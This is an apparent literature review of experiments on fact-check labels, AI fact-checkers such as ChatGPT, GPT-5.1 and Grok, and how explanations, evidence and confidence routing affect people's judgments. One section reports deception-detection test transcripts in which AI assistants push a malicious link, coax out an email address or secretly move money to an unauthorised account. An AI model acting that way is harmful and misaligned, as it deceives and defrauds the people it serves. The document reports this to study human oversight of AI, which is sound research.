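The second experiment tested whether labelling true headlines too would help. The researchers told 1,568 people that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, then asked which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. This group was willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. In a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

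The effect of labels on overall belief in false stories depends on how many of those stories carry one. In the first experiment, a label lowered a false headline's rating by 0.033, and a missing label raised it by 0.009. If those effects held at any level of coverage, labels would increase average belief in false headlines whenever fact-checkers labelled fewer than about 21% of them. But the effect of a missing label would probably shrink if readers knew how little fact-checkers had checked. Even at low coverage, readers would not get worse at telling true headlines from false ones, because missing labels raised belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones.

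Other research has found no spillover, or spillover in the opposite direction. In India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, fact-checkers' corrections of some social media posts did not affect belief in uncorrected posts, whether true or false. A single correction may give readers less reason than a labelling system does to assume that everything else has been checked. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), fact-checking, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. The implied truth effect therefore seems to be real but small, at least for belief, and it depends on what readers think a missing label means.

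### ChatGPT 3.5 as a fact-checker

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied how people respond to AI fact-checks. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023, so the experiment is a dated measure of what AI can do, but it is still useful evidence of how readers respond to a tool that is often wrong or unsure.

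All 2,159 US participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Each half of the participants was split into four groups. The control group saw no fact-checks, the second group saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, the third group could click a button to see it, and the fourth group saw human-written fact-checks. The table shows how seeing ChatGPT's answer below every headline changed belief compared with the control group.

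| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |

ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw all the answers than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher). It was 0.3 points lower among people who had the button. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing.

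The four true headlines that ChatGPT called false account for about 2.6 points of the 4.5-point drop, and the two false headlines it was unsure about account for another 0.9. ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 false headlines as false, but this did little to reduce belief in them. Human fact-checks also did little to reduce belief in false headlines, and helped mainly by raising belief in true ones by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had few chances to raise belief in this way.

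ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, 13 of which were true. People may have believed the two false ones more because ChatGPT had called so many others false, which would resemble the implied truth effect. This explanation is doubtful, though, because belief in the 13 true headlines did not rise significantly.

Giving people a button to see ChatGPT's answers had almost no effect on discernment when everyone who had the button was compared with the control group. Among those who had it, people who chose to see ChatGPT correctly call a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not look. This doesn't mean that the warning made them believe it. The researchers decided at random who got the button, but participants decided when to press it, and some may have pressed it to confirm what they already believed. About half of them looked at nearly every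 answer and the rest at only a few, so the gap may also partly reflect differences between those two groups. The comparison with the control group avoids both problems because it includes everyone who had the button, whether or not they pressed it.

The gap between human and AI fact-checks doesn't show that people respond better to humans, because other differences could have contributed to it. Accuracy is the most obvious candidate. The human fact-checks gave the right verdict on all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT gave it on 21, which *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of the data, reports as 52% accuracy. Each human fact-check also opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. Participants knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but the researchers didn't tell the human fact-check group that a person had written theirs. The researchers also added that group a year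 later, at reviewers' request, so they didn't randomly assign people between it and the control group.

### Stronger models with web search

He and colleagues tested a much more accurate tool, a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Across two studies, 705 US adults rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. Participants used both in one study and chose one in the other. The chatbot's verdict was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version, the study and whether the headlines were true or false.

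| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict changed people's trust about as much as a correct one. People resisted more when the chatbot called a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose. Because each person had first rated the headlines without help, these shifts are direct evidence of over-reliance, though not necessarily of deference.

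By a rough calculation from the study where people used both chatbots, a tool that was right on 85% of headlines and wrong on the rest would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by about 1.2 points, compared with only 0.15 for a tool that was right half the time. The calculation leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and assumes people would respond to a worse tool in the same way. It suggests that better tools improve discernment, mostly because they give more correct verdicts and not because people become much better at spotting wrong ones.

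The 80% to 91% accuracy may not carry over to other claims. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking websites and told the chatbot to cite such websites where possible, so it could often look up the answer. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, evaluated 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved the models' accuracy only moderately, even though fact-checks of the claims were available online.

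*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, compared people using GPT-4o with people using an ordinary search engine. It used 70 questions from before the model's training data ended and 70 from after. The table shows accuracy for the lowest- and highest-scoring of four educational groups.

| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |
| Lowest group with search engine | 68.7% | 72.3% |
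| Lowest group with GPT-4o | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| Highest group with search engine | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Highest group with GPT-4o | 85.0% | 82.7% |

People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, so they weren't simply copying all its answers. But the lowest group's results followed the model's. With a search engine, this group did slightly better on the later questions than on the earlier ones, but with GPT-4o its accuracy fell by five points on the later questions, where the model also did worse. The highest group did about as well with either tool. This pattern would be expected if people who were worse at the task relied more on the model, but with 70 questions in each set, differences of a few points may be due to chance. When GPT-4o could also search the web, the lowest group scored 81.0% on the earlier questions and 76.7% on the later ones, and the highest group scored 87.7% and 86.7%.

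AI systems can also correct people without being asked. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group. They were more likely to say they felt better informed.

### AI fact-checks on X

Users of the social network X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million fact-check requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They also ran an experiment with 1,592 US adults, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently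 to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. In the experiments by He and colleagues, by contrast, the chatbot's political slant made little difference to how far people followed it.

Grok's accuracy on the posts that people ask about is harder to measure, because professional fact-checkers often disagree about those posts. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version of the study by Renault and colleagues compares Grok with three fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Experiments that use clearly true and clearly false headlines leave out much of this difficulty.

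Wack and Warren analysed requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Its verdicts may be wrong, but another AI system agreed with about four in five of them in a sample of the same posts. People who ask for a fact-check may therefore doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, so a tool that only flags falsehoods can't resolve much of their doubt.

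Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers who want to check those answers have to find the evidence themselves.

X's other fact-checking system, Community Notes, lets users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. X displays only notes that raters find helpful and that describe the post as potentially misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X's rules keep those notes hidden. X therefore doesn't offer the "TRUE" labels that removed the implied truth effect in the experiment.

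Notes were also rare, appearing on only 968 of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Even if Grok had called all 968 of these posts false, they would make up only about a tenth of the posts it called false. That is below the 21% coverage at which labels would start to reduce average belief in false headlines, if the small effects in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues applied on X.

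AI systems now write some of the notes, which increases coverage. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86% increase in the number of helpful notes shown on X. Most of the AI-written notes that raters found helpful were on posts where no human had proposed a note. But AI may be displacing human work. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch.

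*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI that wrote fact-checking notes on X for three months. Raters found 13.07% of its notes helpful enough to display, a higher rate than 84.7% of individual human writers achieved. Human-written notes as a whole had a higher rate, 18.02%, but they were also more likely to get a "not helpful" status (4.13%, compared with 1.12% for the AI's notes). The AI posted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which makes the comparison less reliable. These figures measure raters' approval, not whether readers became better at telling true from false.

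AI fact-checks may be weakest on new claims, before human fact-checkers have published anything. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR put 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". But the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that chatbots got some recent claims wrong and corrected several of their answers only after Full Fact had published its own fact-checks. In one case Grok corrected an error but then introduced another, the false claim that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Grok usually replies within seconds, so it may answer questions about a claim before there is a reliable fact-check for it to find.

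### Trust in human and AI fact-checkers

Some experiments measure what people think of a fact-checker instead of how well they judge claims. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, showed 480 people fact-checks from a human, an AI system or both working together. People associated AI more strongly with machine-like qualities, such as objectivity, but rated AI fact-checks as lower in quality and viewed them more negatively. Having a human and an AI system work together raised perceived quality.

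Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied why 291 US adults trusted or distrusted fact-checks. The fact-checks came from a human or from an AI system that cited evidence about the claim, cited typical features of fake news or gave no explanation. People's trust depended on whether they saw algorithms as more objective and precise than humans or as lacking human judgment. They understood the evidence-based approach better than the feature-based one, but it was more likely to make them think an algorithm lacked the necessary judgment. An explanation that is easier to understand may therefore reduce trust in an AI fact-checker, whether or not its verdict is right.

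Neither result shows which source makes people more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong verdicts attributed to different sources. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) calls the evidence on warning-label sources mixed. In an experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, labels attributed to AI reduced trust in news posts more than labels from other sources did, but only among people with low trust in news organisations.

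People's stated opinions of a source also poorly predict whether they will follow it. Labels changed the beliefs of people who distrusted fact-checkers, and chatbots changed people's trust in headlines even when their politics differed. A reader who rates AI fact-checks poorly in a survey may still accept their mistakes.

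## Which parts of an AI assistant's answer help people judge, and which mislead them?

An AI fact-check usually gives a verdict along with other material, such as an explanation, a confidence score, quotations from web pages or links to sources. Readers can compare a quotation with the claim, but a verdict alone gives them nothing to assess. Researchers have therefore shown people different parts of AI answers to find out which ones help them judge correctly.

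### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations had seemed likely to reduce over-reliance, because people who see a tool's reasons might notice when those reasons are bad. The AI in this study was about as accurate as the participants. With its advice, people were more accurate than either they or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will make them more accurate.

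In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations. People with explanations did 0.07 standard deviations better on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Many of the explanations in these studies were highlighted words, rules or certainty scores rather than the fluent paragraphs that language models write.

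In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested AI explanations on 80 online workers, who each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT 3.5 had written from those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

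| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall accuracy | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.01 |

Explanations and passages raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, and people with explanations took less than half as long. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did 14 points worse than people with no help. Some found the explanations convincing, especially ones that quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and deferred to ChatGPT, saying they just trusted it.

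Si and colleagues also tested two remedies for over-reliance. One group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, and another saw both the explanation and the passages. Both reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone did. Showing both sides also requires ChatGPT to argue for a falsehood every time. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as evidence of a second visit and stated that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the displays.

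### Links and contradictions

Many AI products list links under an answer instead of reproducing whole passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of links and explanations separately. In their experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study got it right.

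| What people saw with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations again made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made people more accurate in both cases, so they did more than increase agreement. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit on wrong answers. The experiment had no group that answered without Theta, so it can't measure over-reliance.

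Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they were given links but opened none, and 19.5% if they were given no links. People chose when to click, so they may have clicked more when they already had doubts. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so opening one could expose Theta's mistake. Broken or misleading links would not have this benefit, but could still make an answer look trustworthy. Some participants said they found answers more credible just because they came with sources.

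Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People were right 30.3% of the time when they saw one of these three, and 16.7% of the time when they saw one of the other nine. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, about 70% of people gave Theta's wrong answer.

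### Nine ways to show one fact-check

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind by dividing up the output of one AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and copies out relevant quotations. It then explains what the quotations imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

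The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs with that verdict as its confidence. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual online workers, who could search the web but had no help from the AI, were right on 75.1%.

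The main comparison of displays used the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these. One group of workers had no AI help, and nine other groups of about 70 people each saw a different display:

- One group saw only the AI's search results.
- One group saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence score. These ranged from a bare verdict to the AI's entire output.
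- One group saw two opposing outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

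The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. The paper gives the score without AI help as 69.3% in a caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The scores on the two halves also imply 67.3%.

Evidence helped people when the AI was right and did not measurably hurt them when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but lowered their performance by about 16 points when it was wrong. These people saw the same kind of evidence as the evidence group, and the display warned them that the verdicts could be incorrect. Adding a confidence score as well made little difference.

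Neither the search results alone nor the two opposing outputs made a significant difference. People who saw only search results scored 68.7%, even though they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. The evidence display probably worked better because the AI had already picked out the useful quotations. People who saw opposing outputs scored 64.9%, the lowest of any group. They had twice as much text to read as anyone else, and may have ignored it. This display is much simpler than the multi-round debates that researchers have tested as a method of scalable oversight.

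The harm from verdicts and reasoning is better established than the benefit from evidence. The researchers compared nine displays with one baseline and report no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. A simple correction divides the threshold by nine, lowering it to about 0.0056. The overall gain from evidence (p = 0.023) and the gain on sentences the AI got right (p = 0.009) miss this threshold. The harm from showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001) meets it.

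The finding that evidence did no harm is also imprecise. Judging by the margins of error for the other displays, the true effect of evidence on sentences the AI got wrong could be anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten.

Paying people for accuracy did not stop the AI's verdicts and reasoning from misleading them. In a further experiment, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they scored at least 80%. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than people without AI help.

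### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not increase over-reliance on the AI when evidence was easy to read. They showed 208 online participants eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI system's verdict, its certainty score and two evidence documents that people could open without leaving the page. The AI was wrong on half the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

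| Group | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People were about twice as likely to use a right prediction as a wrong one. Explanations of the verdict raised the use of right and wrong predictions by three or four points each. Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, but the differences between the groups in this study could be due to chance.

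These results conflict less with those of Jain and colleagues than they seem to. Everyone in the experiment saw both the AI's verdict and the evidence, so the experiment can show only what an explanation adds to them. It can't show that the evidence protected people from wrong verdicts. The percentages also aren't accuracy scores, because people who asked for more research didn't say whether the claim was true.

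In both studies, people made good use of evidence when it was in front of them. When Warren and colleagues asked people in early trial sessions to judge whether each claim was true, they often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers therefore changed the question to direct attention back to the AI. In the main experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where links led to outside websites, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Checking took less effort when the documents were on the same page, which probably explains part of this difference.

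People also seem to read less of the evidence when they are given an explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Kim and colleagues also found that people clicked fewer links when an explanation was present, but the drop was smaller and could be due to chance.

Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. They often took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although anyone can put numbers in a document. The researchers also warn that an AI system could promote a false story by quoting selectively or out of context. The fact-checkers in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had designed them to choose deceptive evidence.

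### When a verdict is worth showing

Whether people do better with explanations or with evidence alone depends on how often the tool is right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw explanations instead of passages were 8 points more accurate when ChatGPT was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If q is the tool's accuracy, people do equally well with explanations and passages when 8q = 19(1 − q), so q is about 70%. The table shows this break-even accuracy for three experiments, and the accuracy above which people would do better by adopting every verdict than by reading explanations and deciding for themselves.

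| Experiment | Explanations beat evidence if the tool's accuracy is above | Adopting every verdict beats explanations if the tool's accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 70% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues | 75% | 44% |
| Jain and colleagues | 74% | 76% |

For Kim and colleagues, "evidence" means Theta's answer with links, and for Jain and colleagues, "explanations" means the display with evidence, reasoning and verdicts.

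In all three experiments, showing people the AI's explanation and letting them decide is almost never the best of the three options, whatever the AI's accuracy. People would do better with evidence if the tool were less accurate, and better adopting its verdicts if it were more accurate. Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that people would respond the same way to a better or worse tool. It also leaves out time, and explanations can save a lot of it.

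### Routing by confidence

A tool's accuracy varies from one question to another, so people need not rely on it equally for every question. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote of several people working without AI help on the other 280. On those 280, the vote was about 11 points more accurate than the AI, or 30 more correct judgments. The combination achieved complementarity, raising accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%.

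This kind of routing works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on sentences where the AI is unsure. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. They did not test it on new ones, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other sentences.

When people saw the AI's search results and evidence for the low-confidence sentences, routing reached 91.3%. But the evidence may not explain the extra two points, because these people were more practised than the comparison group, who had rated the sentences at the start. To collect enough votes on each sentence, the researchers had invited everyone who had taken part in earlier experiments.

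A later wave of experiments compared the two groups more fairly by drawing both from the same, more practised pool. Individuals without AI help were now right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy when people had no AI help and 90.5% when they saw evidence, so most of the earlier two-point gain probably came from practice.

Practised people did worse when they saw all of the AI's output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individuals scored 74.1% without AI help and 70.0% with the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score (p = 0.004). In the earlier wave, the useful parts of the output had roughly offset the harmful ones. Practised people had less to gain from the useful parts, but the verdicts could still lead them away from correct answers.

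### A test on harder and more varied questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual research, puzzles, long stories and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. They left out one set of 300 because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got nearly all of them right, and they used some of the others to set the rules for routing. On the remaining 952, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of three people. These people could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

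The best routing rule reached 69.3% accuracy. This gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions, and the study was much too small to distinguish it from chance. Part of the problem was that the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect routing rule would have reached only about 78%.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. Routing would also be most useful for deception, since people and the AI often made different mistakes there. In one set of transcripts, people were better at noticing an assistant coaxing someone into giving away an email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links.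 Xu and colleagues suggest routing questions by the type of threat instead, but they noticed this pattern after seeing the results and have not tested it on new transcripts.

The researchers also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 such questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

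| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's answers | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With its two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Change | +17.4 points | +5.3 points |

Only the gain on questions that the AI got right was statistically significant. People benefited from adopting right answers, but the experiment did not show that they got better at catching wrong ones. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance and report that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61.0% of the time even when it was wrong. It does not fit the definition of over-reliance given earlier, because accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong rose slightly, if it changed at all. The benefit was also smaller for groups, as the accuracy of a three-person majority vote rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

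The suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. In questions about a long story, for example, people could use a suggested answer to work out what to look for in the text. On some tedious questions, people who saw a wrong suggestion seemed to skip work they would have done correctly on their own. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

### Dividing a question into subtasks

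The second kind of help was subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. If its confidence was below 80%, a person had to supply their own answer. People could also comment on or override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

Delegation worked well when a question was a chain of facts that someone could look up separately, such as which politician joined a council in the year when two other events took place. On 20 research questions of this type, delegation scored 55%, compared with 45% for people without AI help and 30% for the AI alone. Delegation also raised accuracy on 16 questions about long stories from 37.5% to 62.5%. But the AI alone also scored 62.5% on these, and it passed people almost none of the subtasks, so they contributed very little to the improvement.

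On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. Many of these questions were hard to divide into subtasks because they required people to consider several technical constraints at once. In some cases the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, passed none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. Across all 122 questions, the majority vote was right 29.5% of the time with delegation and 35.2% without AI help.

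Delegation failed on the deception transcripts, where people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The final answers were wrong on all 17 transcripts, although guessing would have got about half of them right. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all 14 itself with high confidence. No subtask in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

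People could see the original question but could respond only to the AI's subtasks, and the AI wrote the final answer. Seventeen transcripts are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the cause is clear from the subtasks. Xu and colleagues propose telling the AI to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not yet tested either idea.

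## What makes people check a tool's answer instead of accepting it?

In the experiments above, most people read evidence that was on the same page as the AI's answer, but few opened links to other websites. This fits the argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) that people weigh what they expect to gain from checking an answer against the effort it takes. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

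### The costs and benefits of checking

In an invented example, a right answer is worth 100 cents to someone and a wrong one nothing. The tool is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 80 cents on average. Solving the problem alone always gives the right answer, but the person would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort, so doing that is worth 70 cents.

Suppose the tool adds an explanation that takes 10 cents' worth of effort to check and always reveals whether the answer is right. One time in five, the person finds a mistake and must also solve the problem. The average effort is therefore 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 cents, which leaves 84 cents and makes checking the best choice. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

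| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 70 | 84 | Check |
| The explanation takes 25 cents' worth of effort to check | 80 | 70 | 69 | Accept |
| The problem takes only 5 cents' worth of effort to solve | 80 | 95 | 89 | Solve alone |
| The tool is right 95% of the time | 95 | 70 | 88.5 | Accept |

In the last row, the tool is accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the effort, so a sensible person accepts every answer, including the 5% that are wrong. If a right answer were worth 1,000 cents, checking would be the best choice again.

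Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones. The researchers had expected no effect in the small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, but had expected one in the medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a highlighted route, and people who had them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall. Only 15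 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

The researchers also measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer if they also got an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that such pay made people follow AI advice less and answer more accurately.

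Mazes are an unusually favourable test, because the explanation always exposed the AI's mistakes and everyone knows a route cannot go through a wall. Participants had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but not how often they rejected right ones. But overall accuracy rose in the largest mazes, so the highlighted routes did not simply make people reject more suggestions, right or wrong.

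### Explanations that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer. The paper compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take a very long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection.

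Many explanations don't give people a way to check the answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights phrases that praise the special effects. The highlights make the classification look reasonable, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a passage from a trusted source stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace.

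An explanation can be enough to check the answer to one question but not another. A route to one exit of a maze proves that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. To check that, people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. Sometimes people can also confirm an answer but not rule it out. If a suggested route goes through a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

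Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which could have influenced their judgments.

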